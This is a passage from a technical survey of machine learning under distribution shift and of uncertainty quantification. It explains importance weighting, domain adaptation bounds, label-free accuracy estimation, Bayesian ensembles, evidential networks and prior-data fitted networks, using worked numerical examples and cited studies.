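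The cost is a noisier estimate. If n independent cases have losses with the same variance σ², the variance of their weighted average is σ² Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)². A plain average of m cases has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

With 100 cases from the first hospital, 80 of them young, n_eff is 100²/156.25 = 64, a modest loss from 100. But if 99 cases have a weight of 1 and one case has a weight of 99, n_eff is 198²/(99 + 99²), or about 4. Half of the estimate then depends on whether the model was right about one patient. For an error rate near 20%, the standard error rises from 4 percentage points with 100 equal weights to about 20 points. Capping the largest weights steadies the estimate but pulls it back toward the first hospital's mix of patients.

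Reweighting can't correct for kinds of cases that are missing from the training set. The ratio then has a zero in its denominator, but the problem doesn't show up in the calculation, which only reweights cases that exist. If 10% of the patients a model is used on are over 90 and the training set has none that old, the weighted error describes only the other 90% of patients. The error rate among patients over 90 could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so the overall error rate is uncertain by 10 percentage points, however many younger patients the training set has. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes such gaps as typical of modern problems with many input variables.

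With many variables, hardly any new case exactly matches an old one, so predictions rely on the assumption that similar inputs have similar outcomes. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) give an example in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* where this assumption fails. Points lie at equal distances along a line, with training cases at the odd positions and cases in use at the even ones. Every training case has outcome 0 and every case in use has outcome 1. Covariate shift holds because no input occurs in both sets, and the two sets of inputs are almost indistinguishable if the points are close together. Yet a cut-off model fitted to the training cases is wrong about nearly every case in use. The example is contrived, but they use such constructions to prove a general result that, without labels from the new setting, covariate shift and similar inputs together do not guarantee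 successful learning. They also construct pairs of tasks with identical training data in which reweighting greatly improves the model for one task and makes it much worse for the other.

### A bound on the error after a shift

What would be enough? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a widely used answer for yes/no predictions. For every model h in a chosen family, with probability at least 1 − δ,

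ε_use(h) ≤ ε_train(h) + ½D + 4√[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m] + λ

- ε_use(h) and ε_train(h) are the model's error rates on new cases from the two distributions.
- D is a measure of how much the inputs differ. Take two models from the family and compare how often they disagree on training inputs and on inputs in use. D is twice the largest gap that any pair produces. In practice, developers approximate it by training a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart, which requires no outcomes.
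- The square-root term allows for estimating D from only m unlabelled inputs on each side. The number v, the VC dimension, measures the family's flexibility. It is 10 for a linear model with nine predictors. With δ = 0.05, the term is then 0.57 for 10,000 inputs and 0.07 for a million.
- λ is the combined error, in training and in use, of the single model in the family that does best on both together.

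The proof compares h with the best joint model, h*. In use, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which the two models disagree. That rate is at most ½D higher than their disagreement rate on training inputs, which is at most the sum of their training errors. Adding these bounds gives ε_train(h) + ½D + λ, and the square-root term covers the error in estimating D.

In the example with alternating points, D is tiny and λ is nearly 1. λ depends on outcomes in use, so it cannot be measured from unlabelled data. Many adaptation methods nevertheless concentrate on D, by learning features that look alike in both settings. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which such features matched and the training error was small, but the model still failed. Matching can even increase λ. *Joint Contrastive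 Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an experiment in which the best joint error was much higher with features from one matching method than with those from an ordinary pretrained network.

The bound is also only a ceiling on the error rate. It doesn't predict the actual error, and it says nothing about calibration.

### Why unlabelled inputs cannot reveal concept shift

Suppose a hospital starts home visits that halve readmissions. The records at discharge look exactly as before, but only 20% of the patients to whom the model gives a 40% risk of readmission now return. No statistic computed from only the inputs and the model's predictions can detect this change, because its value is the same before and after.

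Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even someone who knows the training distribution and the distribution of inputs in use, p_use(x), exactly can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in use only if further assumptions uniquely fix p_use(y|x), the distribution of labels given inputs. They also show that covariate shift and label shift can produce the same unlabelled data but different errors.

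For example, 18% of people at the clinic test positive for the disease, compared with 10.8% in the general population. Either label shift or covariate shift could explain this difference. If it is label shift, the prevalence in the general population is 1% and the test is right 90% of the time. If it is covariate shift, with the test result as the only input, half of those who test positive are ill, as at the clinic, so the prevalence is 6.5% and the test is right 93.5% of the time.

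A shift may also come from how the data are recorded. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that predicts which users of a music service will cancel. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less, which makes cancellation more likely, or because a software fault replaces their activity with zeros, which has no effect on cancellation. The paper estimates the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy for the "will cancel" label that runs from 0 to 1, in two ways. Importance weighting assumes that the users changed. Optimal transport matches new cases to old labelled ones and uses the old outcomes for the new cases, which assumes that only the recorded values changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

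| What changed | Assume no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Fault set activity to zero in half of the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well for the change it assumes, but does worse than no adjustment for the other change. When both changes occurred, making no adjustment worked best. Leest and colleagues propose logging faults in the data pipeline and reproducing them on old labelled cases, which helps only with faults that someone has thought to log.

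The reliable way to correct for concept shift is to collect new outcomes. Detecting that a risk has halved does not take many. Among 50 patients with a stated risk of 40%, a calibrated model implies about 20 readmissions, so a count near 10 would be almost three standard errors too low. Refitting the model takes more outcomes than that. Ben-David and Blitzer's group analyse a way to combine new and old data by minimising α times the error on new cases plus (1 − α) times the error on old ones. A larger α reduces the bias from the old data but makes the model depend more on a small new sample.

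### Predicting accuracy without labels

New outcomes can arrive late. For example, a lender may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults. Researchers have therefore looked for patterns that hold across many real shifts, though no method can work for every shift.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on ordinary test sets with their accuracy after a shift. They plotted each model as a point, using a probit transform to stretch both accuracy scales near 0% and 100%. On several image tasks, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. For new versions of two standard photo collections, the line explained more than 99% of the variation. But fitting such a line requires labels from the new setting.

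*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) showed how to estimate accuracy on new data without the true outcomes. The method uses agreement, the share of cases on which two models give the same label. Whenever models' accuracies on the original and new data lay on a line, the agreements between pairs of neural networks lay on nearly the same line. For a network with 95% accuracy on clear photos, the accuracy line gives 87.4% on photos with artificial fog, and the agreement line gives 88.3%. Where the pattern held, the method's predictions were off by 2 percentage points or less on average. The pattern did not hold for other kinds of model, such as random forests.

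Sometimes accuracy on new data has no clear linear relationship with accuracy on familiar data. Miller and colleagues found that models for detecting tumours in tissue images with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new one. Agreement between the models' predictions was scattered too, so a developer would at least have had a warning.

The more worrying failures involve spurious correlations, which are patterns that help in training but mislead afterwards, like the ink marks around skin lesions. Models that share a misleading pattern agree because they make the same mistakes. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that agreement was then higher than accuracy, which would make predictions of accuracy based on agreement too optimistic. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), among models that memorised wrong training labels and also relied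 on a spurious colour cue, higher accuracy before the shift went with lower accuracy after it, the reverse of the usual trend.

Aggregate results can hide such reversals. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 71,433 chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data. The correlation between models' accuracy before and after the shift was 0.86 across all the X-rays, but −0.60 in a subset of 55,000. Finding such a subset is less surprising because an algorithm had searched for a negative correlation, but they checked the result on models that the search had not used, and random subsets kept the positive trend. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes such positive correlations to benchmarks that lack harmful changes in spurious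 correlations.

Another family of methods predicts accuracy from the model's confidence. If a model were calibrated in use, its average confidence in its top label would equal its accuracy, but a shift often breaks that calibration. Garg's group instead proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC). If a model is right on 80% of labelled cases from the old setting, ATC sets a confidence threshold that 80% of those cases exceed. If only 65% of the new cases exceed it, the predicted accuracy is 65%. In the group's tests, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

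Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, set a separate threshold for each predicted label, because models tend to be overconfident about common labels and underconfident about rare ones. Over 197 shifts in three image tasks, this reduced ATC's average error from 4.4 to 3.5 percentage points, and to 2.9 in a version that first rescales the confidence. But under an extreme label shift, where the new images contained only the two rarest of ten classes, separate settings for each label reduced the average error only from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which leaves the estimate of little use for deciding whether to deploy a model.

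Other recent work uses evidence beyond the model's own outputs. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) takes the expected frequency of each label from the training set instead of from the detector's predictions. Most of its estimates were within 10 points of the true error rate, and they were less sensitive than average confidence to changes in the mix of predicted labels. But if the true label frequencies changed, the training frequencies would be wrong. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds a large pretrained model as a second source of evidence, and *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) aims to put a prediction interval around the estimated performance.

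A good estimate of accuracy could also help correct a model's confidence. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (Bahi, 2026) analyses models that classify the members of a network, such as papers linked by citations. In a simplified setting, a shift multiplies the log-odds that a prediction is correct by a single factor, κ. If κ is 0.5, predictions with 90% confidence are right only 75% of the time, and halving the model's log-odds restores calibration. κ can be calculated from the model's accuracy in use. When the true outcomes were available, one such correction worked on all five real networks tested. When accuracy was estimated from unlabelled data, the method halved the calibration error on artificial shifts but was unreliable on the real networks.

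## Bayesian models and ensembles: uncertainty from many models that fit the data

Bayesian methods average the predictions of all the models that are plausible given the data, so the combined prediction is less confident when those models disagree.

Suppose a hospital has followed only one patient, who was readmitted. The readmission rate that fits this record best is 100%, although a rate of 60% would explain it fairly well too. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which gives each possible model θ a plausibility before anyone has seen the data. It multiplies that plausibility by the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the observed data D. Rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior, p(θ|D). The prediction for a new case is then an average over all models, weighted by the posterior:

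p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ

This average is called the posterior predictive distribution. If every readmission rate is equally plausible at first, this distribution gives the second patient a 2/3 chance of readmission, as Grefsrud and colleagues show. After s readmissions among n patients, the probability is (s + 1)/(n + 2), so ten out of ten gives 92% and a hundred out of a hundred gives 99%. Grefsrud and colleagues note that a prior that pulls estimates toward 50% biases them but leads to fewer confident errors when data are scarce.

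Averaging has a similar effect in logistic regression, because the S-shaped curve flattens near the top. Suppose the best-fitting model gives a patient log-odds of 2.2, or 90%, but log-odds of 0 and 4.4 are equally plausible. These correspond to 50% and 98.8%, which average 74%. If more data narrowed these values to 2.0 and 2.4, the average would be 89.9%, almost the same as the best-fitting model's 90%.

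### A Gaussian process with one training point

For most models, nobody can calculate the average exactly. One exception is the Gaussian process, which predicts a number and puts its prior on whole curves instead of parameters. A function called the kernel sets how closely the curve's values at two inputs are related. The squared-exponential kernel with a variance of 1 and length-scale ℓ is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²))

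Under this kernel, the curve has similar values at nearby inputs and almost unrelated values at distant ones. With a single training point at x₁ and measurement noise of variance 0.01, the variance of the predicted curve at x is

1 − k(x, x₁)²/(1 + 0.01)

The table shows the result when the measured value at the training point is 1 and the prior mean is 0.

| Distance from the training point | Predicted value | Variance | 95% interval for the curve |
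|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.80 to 1.19 |
| 1 length-scale | 0.60 | 0.64 | −0.96 to 2.16 |
| 2 length-scales | 0.13 | 0.98 | −1.81 to 2.08 |
| 3 length-scales | 0.01 | 1.00 | −1.95 to 1.97 |

Three length-scales away, the prediction is almost the same as if there were no data. An interval for a new measurement would be slightly wider, because it must include the noise.

This growth in uncertainty comes from the kernel. If the length-scale were three times as long, the variance at the distance in the second row would be 0.11 instead of 0.64. A kernel for periodic curves would bring the variance back to 0.01 one full period away. With the squared-exponential kernel, the variance cannot exceed the prior variance of 1, so the intervals would be far too narrow if the real curve swung between −10 and 10. The measured value does not appear in the variance formula, so a surprising measurement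 widens the intervals only if the developer re-estimates the kernel.

Haußmann and colleagues compared a Gaussian process with three other methods on a curve they had sampled only in a middle stretch. All four gave similar predictions and intervals within that stretch, but outside it the results depended on each method's assumptions.

Data from the training range may also fail to show which kernel is right. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* constructs two kernels that are identical within the training range but imply different amplitudes beyond it. As the number of training points within the range increased from two to 32, the epistemic uncertainty just outside it rose slightly, from 0.0115 to 0.0145.

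### What neural networks average over

A neural network can have millions of parameters, called weights, and no formula gives their posterior distribution. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Deep Learning* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reviews the methods used instead.

Markov chain Monte Carlo moves through the possible settings of the weights. At each step it proposes a change, then accepts or rejects it by a rule that ensures that, in the long run, it visits each setting in proportion to its posterior probability. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo speeds this up by using the slope of the posterior to propose settings that are distant but still plausible. These methods converge to the true posterior, but nobody knows in advance how many steps they need, and each Hamiltonian step requires several passes through the whole training set. Even for small image classifiers, the runs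 in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) took several hours on eight graphics processors.

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, often a separate bell curve for each weight. Training adjusts the centres and widths of these curves to fit the data well while staying close to the prior. Using separate curves only doubles the number of parameters, but it leaves out how the weights vary together. Describing that fully for a million weights would take about 500 billion numbers.

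The Laplace approximation takes a network trained in the ordinary way and places a bell curve around its final weights. The curve is narrow in directions where a small change in the weights would make the fit much worse, and wide where it would make little difference. The method doesn't change the original training, but it covers only one region of plausible weights. The full calculation is also too large for big networks, so developers simplify it, for example by treating each layer separately.

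Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. In dropout sampling, the developer leaves dropout on during prediction, runs the same input perhaps 30 times, and measures how much the answers vary. In theory, this is a form of variational inference. It needs no extra training, but each prediction takes many runs. He and colleagues report that dropout sampling tends to be less well calibrated than other methods.

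A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately, usually from different random starting weights and with the examples in a different order. Ten networks take about ten times as much computation to train and run as one, and about ten times as much storage. Each member fits the data well, but the members are not random draws from the posterior. How much they disagree depends partly on how the developer trained them. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) lists the learning rate, the batch size and the strength of the penalty on large weights among the settings that affect this disagreement. Developers usually choose these settings without considering that effect. A variant, the repulsive ensemble, adds a penalty when members give similar outputs.

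### Splitting uncertainty into noise and disagreement

With several plausible models, one can ask how much of the total uncertainty comes from the noise that each model predicts and how much from disagreement between the models. Let m(θ) be the average outcome predicted by model θ, and let μ be the average of m(θ) over all the models. The distance of an outcome y from μ then has two parts:

y − μ = (y − m(θ)) + (m(θ) − μ)

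Squaring both sides gives two squared terms and a cross term, 2(y − m(θ))(m(θ) − μ). For any given model, y − m(θ) averages zero, so the cross term averages zero too. This leaves

total variance = average of Var(y|θ) + variance of m(θ)

The first term is the average noise, usually interpreted as aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the disagreement, interpreted as epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two equally plausible models predict the length of a hospital stay. One predicts 4 days with a noise variance of 1, and the other predicts 8 days with a noise variance of 3. The average noise is 2. Both predictions are 2 days from their average of 6, so the disagreement is 2² = 4 and the total variance is 2 + 4 = 6.

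For labels, researchers usually replace variance with entropy. For a yes/no question with probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

It is highest, at 0.69, when p is 50%, and zero when the answer is certain. The split becomes

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the models + mutual information

Simeone and Romano explain that the mutual information measures how much one more outcome is expected to reduce uncertainty about which model is right. It is zero when all the models make the same prediction.

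| Probabilities from two equally plausible models | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The average prediction is 50% in every row. Heiss and colleagues compare the first row to several doctors who all say they cannot make a diagnosis, and the last row to doctors who give contradictory diagnoses with full confidence. A patient of the second group might reasonably ask for another test.

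### When the models agree on a wrong answer

Disagreement among plausible models reveals an error only if some of them avoid it. Suppose the true relation is a curve, but the model family contains only straight lines. With thousands of cases, the posterior concentrates on a single line and the disagreement disappears, although the line is still wrong wherever the curve departs from it. For this reason, Simeone and Romano say that mutual information is a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty only if the prior and the likelihood are well specified.

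Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, propose a target that includes this kind of error. They measure how much worse a prediction is expected to be than one made by someone who knew the true function, averaged over all the functions that the data leave plausible. For squared error, this is

epistemic uncertainty = variance of the plausible functions + (prediction − average of the plausible functions)²

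The disagreement within an ensemble estimates only the first term. In tests where both terms were known, the epistemic estimates of all 17 methods followed the first term more closely than the sum of the two.

One reply is to make the posterior less dependent on the assumed likelihood. Simeone and Romano describe a generalised posterior, proportional to

prior × exp(−λ × n × average training loss)

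With log loss and λ = 1, this is the ordinary posterior. A smaller λ gives the data less weight and keeps more models plausible, while a different loss can limit the influence of a few outliers. Neither change helps if the true relationship is curved and every model in the family is a straight line.

Members of an ensemble can also agree because training has worked well. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* demonstrates this with simulated problems in which a hidden coin toss decides whether a certain input has a 10% or a 90% chance of "yes". The data supplied for each problem give no clue about the toss, so the best prediction is 50%, and eight separately trained networks all learned to give it. The correct mutual information is 0.37, as in the middle row of the table, but the ensemble's value fell from 0.23 early in training to 0.00035 at the end. The ensemble therefore failed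 to show that a few observations of that input would have been very informative.

The paper also examines the opposite case, where many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. In a linear model with 60 weights and 20 training cases, doubling the size of the random starting weights quadruples the ensemble's variance on the same data. The variance is correct only if the starting weights are as spread out as the prior. Most real ensembles fall between these two extremes. The paper credits Ian Osband and colleagues with a partial answer, which is to draw the starting weights from the prior and anchor the training to them, so that the ensemble members become samples from the posterior.

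Heiss and colleagues instead correct the disagreement afterwards, using a calibration set. Their method uses one factor to adjust every member's confidence and another to stretch or shrink the differences between members. Suppose two members give log-odds of 1 and 3, for an average probability of 84%. Doubling their distance from the midpoint gives 0 and 4, and the average falls to 74%. If both members give 2, stretching changes nothing. This lets a developer lower confidence in unfamiliar regions without lowering it everywhere. On text classification tasks, the method reduced log loss by up to 15% compared with the best existing calibration methods. Stretching can't help when the members agree completely.

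### Why accurate sampling can fail under covariate shift

Izmailov and colleagues found that methods that come closer to the true posterior cope worse with unfamiliar inputs, the opposite of what we would expect if Bayesian averaging were the ideal. They cite a network for classifying small photographs, sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, that was over 5 percentage points more accurate than an ordinarily trained network on normal test images. On heavily pixelated images, it was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

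They explain the failure with images of handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are always black (value 0). The network multiplies each pixel by a weight, and any weight times 0 is 0, so the training data contain no information about the weights for these pixels. The posterior for these weights is therefore the same as the prior, and sampling gives them random values. If noise turns the corners grey in a test image, the network multiplies the grey values by random weights and passes the result on to later layers. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes these weights to zero, so the network ignores the corners.

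In a neural network, the random weights change the average prediction as well as lowering the confidence, because the later layers are not linear. In a linear model, they cancel out in the average and only lower the confidence, so the central prediction is the same as with ordinary training.

The problem extends beyond black pixels to any weighted sum of inputs that is constant across the training set, such as the difference between two pixels that always match. Small training sets can contain more of these constant sums by chance. Izmailov and colleagues found that sampled networks could also do worse than ordinary ones when training data were very scarce.

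Their remedy is a different prior for the first layer:

prior variance in a direction = α × variance of the training inputs in that direction + a small constant

The weights therefore stay near zero in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. This prior uses no outcomes, so it does not count the evidence twice. It improved accuracy on most kinds of altered images and often made the sampled networks competitive with deep ensembles, but when the photographs' contrast was altered, the sampled networks still did worse than ordinarily trained ones. These results come from small networks, because sampling larger ones takes so much computation, and they concern accuracy more than calibration.

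Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member is an ordinary network with a penalty on its weights, and dropout sampling also stays close to ordinary training. Their robustness here comes from that penalty, so it is not evidence that they approximate the posterior well. The fault arguably lies in the standard prior rather than in Bayesian averaging, since that prior gives every pixel's weight the same chance of being large. But if choosing a better prior requires knowing how future inputs will differ, sampling the posterior more accurately will not provide that knowledge.

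### Evidential networks

Evidential deep learning aims to save computation by using one network, instead of many, to estimate both the label probabilities and how much evidence supports them. For K labels, the network outputs a positive number αₖ for each label. The sum of these numbers, Φ, increases with the amount of evidence. The probability of label k is αₖ/Φ, and K/Φ measures the lack of evidence. With two labels, outputs of 1 and 1 give each label a probability of 50% with no evidence (K/Φ = 1), while outputs of 50 and 50 give the same probabilities with a lot of evidence (K/Φ = 0.02).

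The difficulty is that training data show what happened in each case, but never how sure the network should have been of its probability. Haußmann and colleagues give a common training loss for these networks, which for each case is

Σ [(pₖ − yₖ)² + pₖ(1 − pₖ)/(Φ + 1)] + a penalty

where pₖ = αₖ/Φ and yₖ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. For a fixed set of probabilities, raising Φ always lowers the second term. In the example with two labels at 50%, that term is 0.167 when Φ is 2 and 0.005 when Φ is 100. The loss therefore rewards high reported evidence however few cases there are, and only the penalty, whose strength the developer chooses, holds it back.

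A more general objection comes from a 2022 proof by Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman, cited in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, that minimising a loss of this kind does not reward faithful reporting of a network's epistemic uncertainty. Haußmann and colleagues add that the reported epistemic uncertainty may not disappear even with unlimited data. The approach needs only one run per prediction, and its scores may still be useful for some tasks, but they are hard to defend as measures of how much the training data leave undetermined. An evidential network was also among the worst of the 17 methods that Wizgall and colleagues tested.

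### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to mean too many different things. "Aleatoric", for example, can mean the randomness in the process that produced the data, a model's current estimate of that randomness, or the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data. These quantities can differ greatly when data are few.

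For the hospital with one readmitted patient, the entropy of the 2/3 prediction is 0.64. The average entropy over all plausible readmission rates is 0.50, so the mutual information, which estimates how much unlimited data would reduce the entropy, is 0.14. If every patient returns, unlimited data would reduce the entropy from 0.64 to 0, over four times the estimate. If half of them return, the entropy would rise to 0.69. The estimate can be this far off because it averages over all the rates that are still plausible, and one patient rules out very few of them.

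Bickford Smith and colleagues instead define uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects from the best available action. This gives variance if the loss is squared error and entropy if it is log loss. The reducible part of this uncertainty depends on which data the decision-maker plans to collect.

*Position* compares definitions of epistemic uncertainty that give opposite results in the last row of the entropy table, where two models predict opposite answers with certainty. Mutual information is at its maximum there, but a measure based on how many models remain plausible is almost zero, because only two are left.

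Estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty often rise and fall together. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026), which studies models that label each part of an image, notes that the measure that works best for a task may not be the one recommended in theory. As a network becomes large, its epistemic estimate can shrink toward zero, so the total reflects mostly aleatoric uncertainty.

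Other results are more encouraging. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains separate parts of a network to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty. The epistemic part learns from prediction errors, and the aleatoric part learns from ambiguity in the labels, such as disagreement between annotators. On five benchmarks, this made the two estimates much less correlated without reducing predictive performance. In related experiments, *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) found that the epistemic estimate helped to identify wrong predictions, while the aleatoric estimate was nearly the same for right and wrong ones. The approach needs some record of which cases are ambiguous, which a hospital with a few hundred patients and one outcome for each does not have.

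Wizgall and colleagues show that a low correlation also does not prove that either estimate is right. They took the inputs from 13 real datasets and generated outcomes from known distributions of functions, so they could calculate the correct aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for every case. The correct values were correlated, at 0.42 on average when they measured epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the plausible functions. Compared with that baseline, the methods' estimates were less entangled than earlier studies had suggested, but some were still badly entangled. One method based on decision trees gave two estimates with a correlation of 1.00, so the second added no information about which cases were more uncertain.

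Across the 17 methods, the correlation between estimated and correct rankings of cases ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. The tests used simulated outcomes and covered only predictions of numbers, but they suggest that epistemic uncertainty is harder to estimate. The two best methods both used Gaussian processes. One of them, SNGP, attaches a Gaussian process to a neural network and constrains the network so that inputs that are far apart also have internal values that are far apart. Without such a constraint, a network can give an unfamiliar input the same internal values as a training case, and the Gaussian process then cannot distinguish the two. Adding the constraint improved four other methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network, but it did not improve the epistemic estimates of ensembles or dropout sampling,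 which rely on disagreement between predictions.

Distance and disagreement also detect different kinds of novelty. Wizgall and colleagues trained the methods on white wines and used the epistemic estimates to tell red wines from new white ones. Most red wines are chemically far from the white ones, and both SNGP and a deep ensemble separated them almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.98 and 0.97. When the group compared only red and white wines equally far from the training data, the reds differed mainly in their combinations of properties. SNGP's AUC then fell to 0.55, close to chance, and the ensemble's to 0.67, the best of any method.

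## Pretrained models that predict from a few examples

Sampling the posterior of even a small neural network can take hours, and each new dataset requires sampling again. With a prior-data fitted network (PFN), most of the computation happens in advance. Developers train the network on millions of simulated datasets, and it can then predict from a new, small dataset in seconds. TabPFN and TabICL are PFNs for tables in which each row is a case, such as a patient, and each column is a measurement.

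### From simulated tables to a prediction

Shi, Liu and Guo (2026), in *TabCUQ*, describe how pretraining works:

1. A simulator draws a random rule for generating data from a prior that the developers have designed.
2. It uses the rule to generate a table, and splits the rows into a labelled context and some queries whose outcomes it hides.
3. A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, receives the context and the queries and outputs a probability for every possible outcome of each query.
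4. The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the hidden outcomes, using log loss, and adjusts the network's weights. It then starts again with a new rule.

To use the trained network, a hospital supplies its 200 patient records as the context and a new patient's record as the query. The weights stay fixed, and one pass through the network gives the probability of readmission. If the outcome is a number, the network gives a probability distribution over its possible values.

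The prior is the simulator. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) describes TabICL's simulator, which draws a random diagram of causes and effects and feeds noise through it. Some of the resulting variables become the input columns, another becomes the outcome, and the rest stay hidden.

### Why this training leads to the posterior predictive distribution

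Take the hospital that has followed only one patient, who was readmitted. Suppose a simulator draws a readmission rate, with all rates equally likely, and then generates one context patient and one query patient. Among the simulated tables in which the context patient returned, high rates are more common, and the query patient returns in two thirds of them. The network receives the same input in all these tables, so it must give the same probability p each time. Its average log loss is

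−(2/3) ln p − (1/3) ln(1 − p)

This is 0.84 when p is 0.9 and reaches its minimum of 0.64 when p is 2/3. That is the posterior predictive probability for this prior, obtained without calculating a posterior.

The general argument is the same. Let π(y) be the frequency of outcome y among all simulated tables with a given context and query, which is by definition the posterior predictive distribution under the simulator's prior. If the network outputs q(y), its expected log loss is

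−Σ π(y) ln q(y) = −Σ π(y) ln π(y) + Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/q(y)]

The first term on the right does not depend on the network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from π. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. So the network minimises its loss by matching the posterior predictive distribution for every context and query.

A real network may not reach this minimum, because its size and the number of simulated tables are limited and the optimisation is imperfect. Even a network that did reach it would match the posterior under the simulator's prior, which may describe the hospital's patients poorly.

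### Context, amortisation and prior error

Hülskamp's group separate these problems by comparing a PFN's log loss with that of an imaginary forecaster who knows the true probabilities in every task. They divide the excess into three kinds of error:

- **Context error** comes from having only a small dataset, and even the exact posterior predictive distribution would incur it. For the hospital with one patient, it equals the mutual information, 0.14.
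- **Amortisation error** is the gap between the network's output and the posterior predictive distribution. If the network gave 70% instead of 66.7%, it would add 0.003.
- **Prior error** arises because real tasks differ from simulated ones.

In full, with λ as the share of real tasks that the simulator could have produced,

excess loss = coverage + λ × (amortisation + context + transport) + (1 − λ) × off-support

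The prior error consists of the coverage, transport and off-support terms. Coverage measures how far the real tasks are from the closest ones the simulator can produce. Transport is positive when the tasks that the network handles badly are more common in use than in the simulations. For tasks outside the prior, the off-support term compares the network with the closest task inside the prior, and it can be negative if the network generalises beyond its simulations.

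Pretraining on simulated tables directly reduces only the amortisation error, which is the gap between the network's predictions and the exact posterior predictions under its prior. Nobody has yet measured the error terms that come from the prior for prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), so we can't infer how well a network will do on real data from how well it approximates its posterior.

### How close the approximation is

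The true posterior for TabICL's own simulator is infeasible to compute, partly because of the hidden variables, so Hülskamp and colleagues built a simpler prior, in which a small neural network with random weights turns four inputs into the probability of a label. They pretrained TabICL networks on it from scratch and tested them on hundreds of new tasks, with 4 to 4,096 cases in the context. For each task, they ran 24 Markov chains of 60,000 steps each as a reference for the true posterior.

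The sampled reference had a slightly lower log loss than the PFN. With 64 or more cases, both were well calibrated, with slopes within 0.03 of 1.

Calibration was good on average, but there were larger differences on some inputs. With 4,096 cases in the context, the PFN's probability was outside the range of the 24 chains for over a third of the inputs. Most of the gap between the PFN and the chains came from a few inputs near the boundary between the two labels. With at least 1,024 cases, a tenth of the inputs accounted for over 80% of the gap.

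The approximation also got worse under covariate shift. When Hülskamp and colleagues multiplied the inputs by 1.5, 2 or 3, the gap grew with the multiplier at every context size of 64 or more cases. The labels still came from the same random networks, so the correct posterior had not changed. The gap grew because the PFN had been trained on few such inputs.

### What an ensemble of PFNs adds

PFNs can be pretrained on unlimited simulated data. In these experiments, more pretraining tables reduced the error from finite training data at about the expected rate, but separately trained PFNs still disagreed somewhat. Enlarging the network from 1.5 million to 9 million weights reduced the share of real cases on which two networks chose different labels only from 7.5% to 5.9%.

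Averaging the networks removes the part of the error that differs between them. On 30 real datasets, with 1,000 cases in the context, ensembles of four or eight networks improved the average log probability of the true label by 1.7% to 3.1% over their average member. Variational inference, which explores one region of plausible weights, gained 0.2% to 2.5% over its own central network. Adding Markov chain sampling improved an ensemble by at most another 0.42%.

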